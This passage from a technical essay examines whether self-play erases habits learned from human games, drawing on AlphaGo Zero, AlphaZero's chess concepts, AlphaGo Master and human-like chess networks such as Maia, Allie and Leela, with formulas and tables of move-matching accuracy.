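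The threshold also depends on whether the program is winning. AlphaGo Zero gives an unvisited move a starting $Q$ of 0, halfway between a loss and a win. When the program is ahead, its usual move has a positive $Q$, so the search takes longer to try a rare alternative, and when it is behind, the search tries one sooner.

AlphaGo Zero counters this with random noise at the root, the position where it has to choose a move. The prior there becomes

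$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

where $\eta$ is a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter of 0.03 makes the draws very uneven, so a few moves get a large boost and most get almost none. In a position with about 360 legal moves, a given move gets enough noise to earn a visit from 1,600 simulations in roughly one search in ten, if it starts level with the favourite. A position that comes up in thousands of games therefore gives every move many chances, while one that comes up once may give a rare move none. The program adds no noise deeper in the tree, so an unusual reply several moves ahead still depends on the prior.

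*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, which introduced Gumbel AlphaZero, identifies unvisited root moves as a reason why AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy. To address this, Gumbel AlphaZero samples a set of moves without repeats and compares them. According to *MiniZero* (2023), it adds random numbers to the network's scores, keeps the top few moves, and then spends more simulations on the better ones. The training target comes from $Q$ values, and the value network supplies estimates for moves with no visits. A human policy still affects which moves enter the sample, but a move's target probability no longer falls to zero because the search missed it. However, *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that these estimates can give unvisited moves a large total probability, which is dangerous in games where one bad move loses the game immediately.

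Frankston and Howard's own search method, RMCTS, gives the prior more influence. It allocates simulations in proportion to the prior instead of adapting to results, which lets a graphics processor evaluate positions in large batches. With a budget of 1,600 simulations, a move with a prior of one in 10,000 gets a simulation in about 16% of searches. In the rest, its probability in the training target is exactly zero. In Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, networks trained with RMCTS matched the quality of conventionally trained ones in about a third of the time. The networks started from scratch, so the results don't show how RMCTS would affect a strong human prior.

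Other refinements change how much the evidence counts. In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025), part of the exploration bonus grows with the spread of a move's results. If a move's results vary little, the prior has less influence on how many visits it gets. Oren and colleagues discount advantages that the program estimates poorly. If that discount halved the gap in the worked example, B would need nine rounds to take the lead instead of five. Both methods improved performance in tests, but neither paper measures the effect on a policy learned from people.

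### Errors in the values

The search will not favor a move whose value the program underestimates, even if it visits that move often. The estimate depends on what the program would play next. Frankston and Howard give an example with a single player. Going left ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left scores −3 and right scores 2. A player who chooses at random on the second turn averages −0.5 after going right, so left looks better on the first turn. Their search improves the second choice before evaluating the first. It then estimates the value of going right at 1.98 and gives that move 98.4% of the probability.

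A human policy can create the same trap. If people usually follow B with the wrong move, B scores badly in games played by a network that imitates them, so the network keeps playing A. Search can correct this if it looks far enough ahead to find the right follow-up. Beyond the depth it searches, it relies on the value network, which learned from the program's own games. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states the general condition that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough.

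Because the moving anchor adds up evidence, early mistakes have lasting effects. If the value network rated B worse by 0.05 for the first ten rounds, the odds in the worked example would climb from 9:1 to about 1,300:1. After the network corrected its estimate, the odds would take ten rounds to return to 9:1, and B would need another five to lead. The habit would still disappear eventually, unless training stopped first.

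### Equal moves and random drift

The prediction that odds between equal moves never change assumes perfect estimates. Real estimates of the gap will be slightly above zero in some rounds and slightly below it in others. With a moving anchor, these errors accumulate like steps in a random walk. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds after 100 rounds will typically lie between about 3 to 1 and 25 to 1. After 1,000 rounds the range is much wider, and the human preference may be gone even though it never made the program lose a game. A fixed anchor prevents this accumulation because each round starts from the human odds.

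When move-matching accuracy falls during self-play, some of the fall comes from the network correcting human mistakes, and some may come from drift among equally good moves. Two training runs from the same human network should mostly make the same corrections but drift differently, so they would lose different preferences.

In theory, training does not generally favour one move when several are equally good. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) finds that updates of this kind tend to keep probability spread over the best moves, even without an explicit reward for doing so. When training starts from a human policy instead of a uniform one, the same arithmetic favours keeping the human proportions among those moves. A near-zero temperature in the training targets would work against this, because it gives all the probability to the most visited move,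 even when a move with nearly as many visits is just as good.

### Positions that self-play never reaches

AlphaGo Zero's self-play games all begin from the empty board, so it trains only on positions that its own choices lead to. Suppose a position arises only after five moves, each of which the program plays 10% of the time. In the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run, the position would come up about 49 times. If the program played each move 1% of the time, the position would probably never come up. As the policy becomes more concentrated, more positions become this rare, including some that human players often reach.

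A neural network does not store a separate set of probabilities for every position, so training on one position also changes its moves in others. If a program did store them separately, a habit in an unvisited position would stay as it was. Oren and colleagues make this assumption when they study improvement limited to a set of states, defining the policy everywhere else as unchanged.

Because a network uses the same weights for every position, training can erase a habit that self-play never tested. If the network learns that move A is bad in a thousand positions that self-play reaches, it may also stop playing A in similar positions that self-play doesn't reach. Shared weights can also preserve a bad habit. If A is right in 95 of 100 positions that the network treats as similar, training strengthens A in all of them, including the five where it loses. To learn the exceptions, the network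 needs enough examples of them and enough capacity to distinguish them from the other positions.

The loss function cannot be used to tell which of these effects is stronger, because its only term that affects positions outside the training games is a small general penalty on large weights. The 55% test cannot be used for this either, because both players tend to avoid the same positions. Finding out whether a human habit remains requires putting the network in those positions and looking at its moves.

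## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: training without human games

One way to look for human habits in a network is to show it positions from human games and see which moves it prefers. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. The test could therefore show how much a program plays like people when it has learned nothing from them, but not whether self-play erases human habits. That baseline is needed to tell whether a human-like move by a program that started from human games came from those games or from self-play.

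### Two runs and an imitation network

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and used a network of 20 blocks, where a block is a small group of layers. The second lasted 40 days, used 40 blocks and produced 29 million self-play games, about six times as many as the first. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a 20-block network of the same design to predict moves in the amateur games from KGS.

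The imitation network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had played Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs against its opponent's 48.

The test positions came from GoKifu, a collection of professional games. For each position the networks predicted the next move and the winner.

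| Network | Matched the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results, scaled so that a perfect predictor scores 0 and a network that rates every position as even scores 0.25. AlphaGo Zero had a lower error than the imitation network. Silver and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that the imitation network predicted professional results better, but their table of errors, the source of these figures, shows the opposite.

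Part of the difference comes from how the team trained the networks. To stop the imitation network from memorising game results, they gave the value term in its loss a weight of only 0.01, instead of the equal weight used in self-play. The imitation network also learned from the results of amateur games, in which a late blunder often loses a won position. Still, the self-play networks accurately evaluated positions from professional games they had never trained on. So what AlphaGo Zero learned about winning carried over, at least on average, to positions outside its own games.

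### Why three to five points matter

A network trained only to copy human moves matched professionals' moves 54.3% of the time. Networks trained without human games matched them 49.0% and 51.3% of the time, which is three to five percentage points lower. Strong play in Go coincides with professional play in about half of all positions, and a program can reach that level of agreement without learning from people.

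Move-matching accuracy is a poor test of erasure because AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, matches about 51% of human moves. If a network that started from human games also scored 51% after self-play, it might have lost every human habit, or it might have kept many of them in positions where they do no harm and changed its play elsewhere.

The gap between the imitation network and AlphaGo Zero in matching professional moves probably understates the effect of human data, because the imitation network learned from amateurs. It matched 60.4% of the moves in KGS games it had not trained on, about six points more than in professional games. That difference is larger than the gap between the two networks. A network trained on professional games might have matched professionals more often.

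Positions with an obvious move also make the gap look smaller. If, for example, 40 of every 100 positions have a move that any competent player finds, then the imitation network matched the human move in 14.3 of the other 60, and the smaller AlphaGo Zero matched it in 9. Self-play from scratch would then have produced over a third fewer matches in the positions where players differ. Over a 200-move game, the gap is about 11 moves, and a single move can decide a game.

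The percentages also don't measure how often the two networks agreed with each other. The networks may have matched the professionals' moves in mostly the same positions, or each may have matched many moves that the other missed. In the second case, they would play much less alike than 54.3% and 49.0% suggest.

Networks trained without human games can still differ slightly in how accurately they predict professional moves. Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. Combining the policy and value networks into one slightly lowered accuracy and raised the program's strength by about 600 Elo. Since the training games were identical, the drop in accuracy had nothing to do with losing human habits.

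All these accuracy figures describe the network without search, and search changes the program a lot. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 on its own, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, while the full program was rated 5,185. Silver and colleagues did not publish how often the program's moves after searching matched the professionals' moves.

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" suggests that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play", because the network trained to imitate humans predicted their moves more accurately but played worse. That may be true, but a gap of a few percentage points in accuracy is weak evidence for it. The larger AlphaGo Zero network, which trained for longer, was also closer to professional play than the smaller one. Its size, its longer training, or both could explain this, but the figures give no sign that a program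 moves steadily away from human play as self-play continues.

### Agreement during training

DeepMind's figures cover the end of each training run. Facebook's AI laboratory measured agreement with professional players' moves during training, using its open reimplementation of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess and shogi as well as Go. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a 20-block network that started from random weights and trained on about 20 million self-play games. The researchers compared its moves with those in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015.

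The network's rate of agreement with professionals rose quickly to about 46% and levelled off after roughly 125,000 training steps, a twelfth of the full run, but the network kept getting stronger. It was tested against an earlier prototype that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The new network drew level with the prototype only after about a million steps, and by the end of training it was winning 60% of their games. Most of the climb to superhuman play therefore happened with no visible change in how often the network agreed with professionals.

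Tian and colleagues conclude that improvement after the plateau may not come from predicting professionals better. But the average match rate would also stay flat if the network began to match professionals in some positions and stopped matching them in others. Checking this would require following individual positions from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) to the next.

Backgammon experts changed their openings after studying TD-Gammon, which made the program's play look more human than it had been. The professionals in these test games, however, played before DeepMind had published anything about AlphaGo, so their agreement with ELF OpenGo did not come from either side imitating the other.

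The team also split the games into stages. During the first third of training, agreement on moves 1 to 60 lagged behind agreement on moves 61 to 180, and agreement settled at different levels across the stages. Tian and colleagues attribute the different levels to the greater ambiguity of early moves. When several openings are about equally good, a program and a professional can both play well and still choose differently. In those positions, a program could keep a habit learned from people without playing worse.

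ELF OpenGo's 46% is three points below the figure for AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network, but the two teams used different test games and somewhat different training settings. For example, ELF OpenGo used the search's full visit proportions as training targets throughout the game, which AlphaGo Zero may not have done after move 30. The gap between these two programs, both trained without human data, is as large as the gap between the larger AlphaGo Zero and the imitation network.

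### Corner sequences

Joseki are a more specific test than overall accuracy, because each is a long sequence that a player is unlikely to find by chance. Silver and colleagues present five joseki, common in professional play, that AlphaGo Zero discovered during the three-day run, including the "small avalanche" and a knight's move pincer. They report when each first appeared in self-play and graph how often the program played it afterwards.

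In this timeline, "discovered" means only that a sequence occurred for the first time anywhere in millions of games, some of whose moves were partly random. The five joseki are examples that did appear, and the paper gives no count of common ones that did not. The timeline shows that self-play can reach these sequences, but the frequency graphs are better evidence that the program used them with any regularity.

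Silver and colleagues also tracked which corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often at each stage of training. At 10 hours it was a weak corner move. At 47 hours it was an invasion at the 3-3 point, in a version that professionals also play. The program later found a new variation and switched to that. The researchers report that by the end of training it most often played previously unknown variants of joseki (standard corner sequences).

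AlphaGo Zero adopted a human joseki and later dropped it for something else. This is the closest its training comes to an example of erasure, since a preference shared with human players weakened or disappeared. It shows that self-play can overturn a preference it has built up, as the theory of a moving anchor predicts when a better alternative appears. But the program had found the joseki through its own games, the preference had lasted only a matter of hours, and the network had never trained on human examples of it. The case therefore doesn't show whether a habit learned by imitation would disappear as easily.

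The program's overall progress also partly resembled a human learner's. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much as a beginner does. After 19 hours its games involved life and death (whether a group of stones can escape capture), influence and territory, and by 70 hours they were balanced contests with several fights at once. Unlike people, who learn ladders early, it understood them only late in training. The announcement *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the whole process as accumulating "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days. The joseki support a narrower claim, that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some of what people had found without relying on them, and later replaced part of it.

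### Chess openings

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the best published record of how a self-play network's chess preferences developed. The researchers trained AlphaZero for a million steps and recorded the network's move probabilities, without search, at many points during training. These priors show which moves the network favored, not exactly how often it played them.

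For the first 25,000 steps, the network spread its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves. Then the probability of 1.e4 and 1.d4, the two central pawn moves that people play most, rose within about 30,000 steps, and 1.e4 became established over about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Black's four most common human answers to 1.e4 are the pawn moves c5, c6, e5 and e6. Their combined probability rose from 20%, as expected for four moves out of 20, to 80% by 60,000 steps. After 1.e4 e5, the network briefly adopted both 2.d4 and the usual 2.Nf3, then dropped 2.d4.

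McGrath and colleagues compared this with five centuries of recorded human games, using entropy as a measure of variety. For move probabilities $p(a)$ it is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

in bits, and $2^H$ is the number of equally likely moves that would give the same variety.

| First move for White | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
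| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81, 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0, 8.1 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

Human players at first opened almost exclusively with 1.e4 and took up other opening moves over the centuries, while AlphaZero started out playing all of them and narrowed its choices during training. Both ended up preferring many of the same moves. The human and AlphaZero figures are not quite comparable, because AlphaZero's self-play included deliberate randomness that gave every move some chance of being played, and the human sample for the earliest period has only 135 games.

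The differences between training runs are the most useful part of this study for the question of erasure. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and looked at Black's reply in the Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5), where humans traditionally choose the pawn move 3...a6. Players long considered the alternative 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, championed it at the top level.

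| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| 3...Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on the traditional move and two on the Berlin. McGrath and colleagues note that there is no major theoretical difference between them, so it is not surprising that training can end with either. It is more notable that each run strongly preferred one reply instead of dividing its probability evenly between two of about the same quality. The moving anchor adds up small errors in the estimated values from round to round, which would produce this pattern. Each run may also have learned follow-up play that made its own choice slightly better for it.

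A fifth network could learn from human games, come to strongly favour 3...a6, and then train by self-play. If it still preferred 3...a6 at the end, the human games might be the reason, but many runs reach 3...a6 without them. If it switched to the Berlin, self-play would have removed a human habit, though the habit was not a mistake and the switch might be due to chance. Testing for a lasting human influence would take a set of runs that start from weights trained on human games and a set that start from random weights. If the first set ended on 3...a6 much more often than half the time, that would suggest the influence had lasted.

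### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues also asked whether AlphaZero's network contains the concepts people use to think about chess. They wrote each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. Some, such as material, king safety, mobility and threats, came from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They wrote another 116 themselves, for features like pins, forks and contested files.

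Then they trained a probe for each concept. A probe is a simple formula that tries to recover the concept from the activations $z$, the numbers that one layer of the network computes for a position. It predicts

$$\hat{c} = w^{\top} z + b$$

and the training picks the weights $w$ and $b$ that keep the prediction error small, with a penalty on the size of the weights so that the probe relies on few activations. Keeping the formula simple matters, because a powerful probe could work out the concept for itself from the position. The researchers trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on 30,000 others, and repeated this for every block of the network and many stages of training. As controls, they ran the probes on the raw board and on random numbers in place of a concept.

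Many concepts became much easier to recover during training, often from around 32,000 steps, when the openings were also taking shape. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probe applied after ten blocks explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation. The network also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, never became recoverable. Information on threats and material was easier to find in the middle of the network than near its output, possibly because it was an intermediate step.

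The researchers tested which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's judgment of a position by predicting its value estimate from a handful of them. Material mattered from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The implied values of the pieces settled close to the conventional ones that beginners learn. Before seeing these results, Kramnik read sample games between versions of the program and arrived at a similar order. He thought that the 16,000-step version misjudged material and that later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

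The probes can only find concepts that people have already written down, so anything they find will make the network look human. They show that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses that information, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. The value predictions give slightly more evidence of use, but they are also correlations.

Within those limits, the result shows that a network can learn to represent king safety or mobility without human games. These concepts help predict who will win, so developing them is useful to any strong player. Finding them in a network trained first on human games and then by self-play therefore doesn't show that the network retained them from that first stage.

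A second training run developed the concepts in nearly the same way as the first, but the two runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez. Concepts that every run learns are probably necessary for playing well, so self-play would relearn them even if it had first erased them. The choice between 3...a6 and the Berlin is closer to a convention, since a player has to choose something but the choice matters little. If anything learned from human games survives self-play, it is most likely to be conventions of this kind.

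### Concepts missing from human games

Schut and colleagues looked for the opposite, concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They could not write these down in advance, so they extracted them from the program's choices. For a given position, the search produces a line of play it likes and other lines it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations along which the preferred line always scores at least as high as the rejected one:

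$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred and the rejected line. The inequality is reversed when the plan serves to prevent something. Making $v$ small in this sense forces most of its entries to zero, and the resulting vector is a candidate for what made the program choose one plan over the other. To find concepts the program learned late, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

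The team then trained an earlier version of the network on positions typical of each candidate concept and checked whether it chose the stronger network's moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

Next they tested for novelty by running 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one of the last layers shared by the policy and the value estimate, activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The difference was smaller in the policy layer, 6,771 against 6,544, and almost zero in the two value layers. The team kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

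This is a narrow definition of a concept that people lack. The network had trained on games like its own, so it may just represent familiar kinds of position in more detail. A concept could also be well known to grandmasters but rare in their games because their opponents prevent it. The examples suggest that AlphaZero's novelty lies mostly in how it combines familiar ideas. In one position it moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn into advancing, then withdrew the bishop to e3, where the grandmaster had moved it at once. Schut and colleagues note that provoking pawn weaknesses with a bishop is an old idea. Using the weakness to sacrifice the queen several moves later for lasting pressure may be new.

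The test with four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, gives some support for the claim that these ideas are useful to people. Each solved a first set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move. Converted from the published percentages, the scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
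|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. No control group studied other positions, so some of the gain could have come from an easier second set of puzzles or from practice at guessing AlphaZero's moves. In their comments on the second round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another, which Schut and colleagues attributed to the players' greater familiarity with existing strategies.

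Schut and colleagues think human players and AlphaZero differ in what they consider relevant. Chess players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and they apply these principles in positions where AlphaZero will leave its king in the middle or push the pawns in front of it. Schut and colleagues speculate that AlphaZero is more flexible because nobody taught it these principles. Their experiment could not test whether self-play would make a network drop principles learned from human games, because it included no network trained first on human games and then by self-play.

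### AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Master is the closest match to that missing network, though it plays Go. It started from a network trained to imitate human games, then ran the same self-play loop as AlphaGo Zero. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. DeepMind then played it against the 40-block AlphaGo Zero in 100 games, with two hours per side, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 to 11. In a separate tournament at five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858, which gives AlphaGo Zero an expected score of 87% against Master.

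Master and AlphaGo Zero differed in more than their starting weights, so the human games are only one possible explanation for Master's weaker play. If they did hold Master back, some human habits survived self-play and made it lose games.

| | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero (40 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Imitation of human games | Random |
| Network inputs | Stones and handcrafted features | Stones only |
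| Evaluation in the search | Value network and rollouts | Value network only |
| Network size | Same type of network, number of blocks not stated | 40 blocks |
| Length of training | Not stated | 40 days, 29 million games |

Any of the factors in the lower four rows could account for some of the 327 points. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run was its second, and the team had retuned the search settings for it using the network from the first run. If Master had a smaller network or trained for less time, it might have lost by a similar margin even if it had started from random weights.

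According to Silver and colleagues, Master also used the same rollouts as AlphaGo Lee. In AlphaGo Fan, the rollout policy had learned from human games on Tygem. If AlphaGo Lee and Master used a similar policy, moves that imitated human patterns helped to score positions in every search Master ran during training. Self-play could not have trained these patterns away, because the rollout policy was separate from the network. Master would then have kept some human influence even if self-play had overwritten everything its network first learned from human games.

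The ratings also limit how much human data can have held the program back. Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, even though it still used a human start, handcrafted features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero was another 327 points stronger than Master. Silver and Hassabis attribute AlphaGo Zero's strength to a method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", but more than three-quarters of the improvement since AlphaGo Lee came while the program still used human knowledge, probably through the new training loop and network design.

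None of this shows how closely Master's play resembled human play. Silver and colleagues report move-matching accuracy and winner prediction for the imitation network and both versions of AlphaGo Zero, but not for Master. They also published no timeline of Master's joseki and no comparison between Master and the imitation network it started from. Silver and Hassabis mention novel techniques in the games Master won against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, which shows at least some departures from human practice. But those moves, like Move 37, came from a search, so they reveal little about the network's own preferences.

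DeepMind thus had the three networks needed to test for erasure, or close substitutes. It compared the strength of all three in some form but left Master out of the comparison with human moves. Master's accuracy at predicting human moves would be hard to interpret anyway, because the other two networks' accuracies are so close. A better test would take corners where professionals strongly prefer some joseki over others of about equal value, and compare Master's move probabilities there with those of its starting network and of several networks trained from scratch. DeepMind published Master's 60 online games but not its network, and the games record only the moves the search finally chose, not the network's probabilities.

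## Maia and other networks trained to play like people

Lichess, a free online chess server, publishes its games with the players' ratings, and most of those players are amateurs. Researchers have used these games to train networks only to predict the move a person will make. Other researchers train very similar networks on self-play games, so we can compare the results of the two kinds of training in chess. The gap is much wider than the one DeepMind found in Go, mainly because the human players in the chess comparison are weaker.

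### Maia

Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues released Maia in 2020. Its networks have the same basic design as AlphaZero's but learned only from human games. Each network covers a 100-point band of Lichess ratings, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, and trained on roughly ten million games from that band. Maia normally plays without search, so its moves come directly from that training.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested three Maia networks, each on players from the rating band it was trained on. The 1100 network matched 51.1% of the players' moves, the 1500 network 52.4% and the 1900 network 53.2%. No model could get close to 100%, because two players with the same rating often choose differently in the same position, and one player may choose differently on another day.

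### Later models on one test set

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on whose games are in the test and which moves the researchers leave out. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an existing test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. Blitz players have only a few minutes for the whole game. The set leaves out the first moves of each game, which people can memorise, and everything after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds.

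| Model | Parameters (millions) | Matched the human move |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 | 57.1% |

Maia-2 replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as input. Allie is built like a language model and reads a game as a list of moves. It also predicts how long a person would think about each move, and its search runs more simulations when that predicted time is longer.

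Maia-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and represents each of the 64 squares separately. An added component adjusts how strongly the squares influence each other according to the position, since two squares on the same diagonal matter to each other only if some piece can use the diagonal. The network receives a player's rating $k$ as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for very weak and one for very strong play:

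$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\,e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

Similar ratings produce similar inputs, so the network can imitate a 1750 player without a separate network for that rating band. Monroe and colleagues also sampled the training games so that every skill level was equally represented.

Part of the improvement comes from information about earlier moves. Maia-2 is given only the current position, while Allie is given the whole game and Maia-3 the current position and the seven before it. In tests by Monroe and colleagues, adding the seven previous positions raised accuracy substantially, but adding 31 brought no further gain. Even GPT-3.5, a general language model, reached 53.7% on this test when given the moves so far, more than either Maia or Maia-2.

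A perfect chess player would gain almost nothing from knowing the earlier moves because, apart from a few rules such as the one on repeated positions, the board contains everything that matters for choosing the best move. Knowing those moves makes people more predictable, since they follow plans and may continue one after the position has changed. Self-play doesn't reward a network for keeping that tendency unless it helps win games.

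### The same design trained on human games and on self-play

Monroe and colleagues also used their design to build a strong chess engine. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program that learns from self-play, following AlphaZero's method. The team trained a new network on a fixed collection of Leela's self-play games to predict the search's move choices and the games' results. In matches of 2,000 games at each of three time controls, Leela was over 100 Elo points stronger with this network than with an older one of about the same size.

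The network design that best predicts human moves can also produce one of the strongest engines, depending on whose games it learns from. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the engine network has 191 million parameters to Maia-3's 79 million and receives no player ratings. But it does show that the design itself doesn't limit a network to human-like play.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) measured how human the self-play networks are by running five Leela networks of this design, without search, on several collections of human games. The five never differed by more than about a point, so the table gives only the paper's main example. All figures leave out the first ten plies (five moves by each side).

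| Test games | Leela | Maia | Maia-2 | Allie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, players rated 900–1100 | 33.6% | 45.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Lichess blitz, 2022 (the test set described above) | 41.3% | 50.8% | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Maia's original test set | 43.1% | 51.4% | 53.0% | 57.2% |
| Over-the-board tournaments, 2020–2024 | 50.7% | 45.2% | 48.5% | 54.5% |

Siu and Istead reran Maia, Maia-2 and Allie on the blitz test, and their figures differ from the published ones by up to 0.8 points, so smaller differences between papers mean little. They did not rerun Maia-3 on this test.

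Leela matches the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones, agreeing with a third of near-beginners' moves and half of the moves in tournament games. Allie is about 15 percentage points ahead of Leela on each of the Lichess sets but only 4 points ahead on the tournament games. That 4-point lead is close to the gap of three to five points between DeepMind's imitation network and AlphaGo Zero, which was also measured on strong players. Training on human games therefore improves the prediction of amateurs' moves much more than that of experts' moves.

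Serious players now prepare with engines, some of them trained by self-play, which may also explain the result on tournament games. Their agreement with Leela may have grown because they learned from such programs, as backgammon players learned from TD-Gammon. These tournament games were played after AlphaGo, unlike ELF OpenGo's test games.

The result also depends on which moves a test leaves out. When the first ten plies are included, Leela's agreement with tournament players falls from 50.7% to 47.7% and Maia's rises from 45.2% to 48.6%, which puts Maia ahead. Most tests of human-likeness in chess discard the opening, even though conventions like the reply to the Ruy Lopez are the habits most likely to survive self-play.

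Chess seems to allow a better test of erasure than Go, where the gap between imitation and self-play networks is too narrow. A chess network that imitates club players starts at about 55% agreement with them, and one trained by self-play reaches about 41%. Researchers could continue training the imitation network by self-play and see where its agreement settles. If it dropped to 41%, little of the network's general resemblance to club players would be left, and if it stopped at 48%, much would remain. Monroe and colleagues trained their human predictor and their engine network separately, so their results do not show how much self-play erases.

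Siu and Istead's own model, UniMaia, goes in the opposite direction, from self-play to human play. It starts from a frozen Leela network and adds a trainable branch that adjusts Leela's calculations based on a written description of the players, such as their ratings and the opening. After training on 67 million positions, far fewer than the 9.15 billion used for Maia-2, UniMaia matched 55.5% of the moves in the blitz test, compared with 41.3% for Leela.

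In 256 test examples, the adjustments were small in the first 14 of the network's 15 layers and large in the last layer and the part that outputs moves. Most of what Leela computes about a position may therefore be useful for predicting people too, with the main differences in how the network turns it into a choice of move. The size of an adjustment is only a rough guide to its importance, though. The Lichess training data had no ratings below 600, and when Siu and Istead asked for play far below that level, the model partly went back to stronger moves. They think this reflects the frozen Leela network underneath. A disposition from the first stage of training reappeared where the second stage had provided no examples, although here the first network's weights could not change at all, as they can in ordinary retraining.

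### What search does to a human policy

Jacob and colleagues found that a moderate amount of search makes a human-like network play more like people, even though search replaces the moves people play with better ones. In chess, they ran Monte Carlo tree search with Maia's move probabilities as the prior and Maia's own value estimates. In Go, they trained a 20-block network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016.

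Every search used 50 simulations per move. The versions differed only in the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, which sets how much weight the search gives to the prior. The table shows the share of human moves each version matched.

| Players predicted | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
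| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

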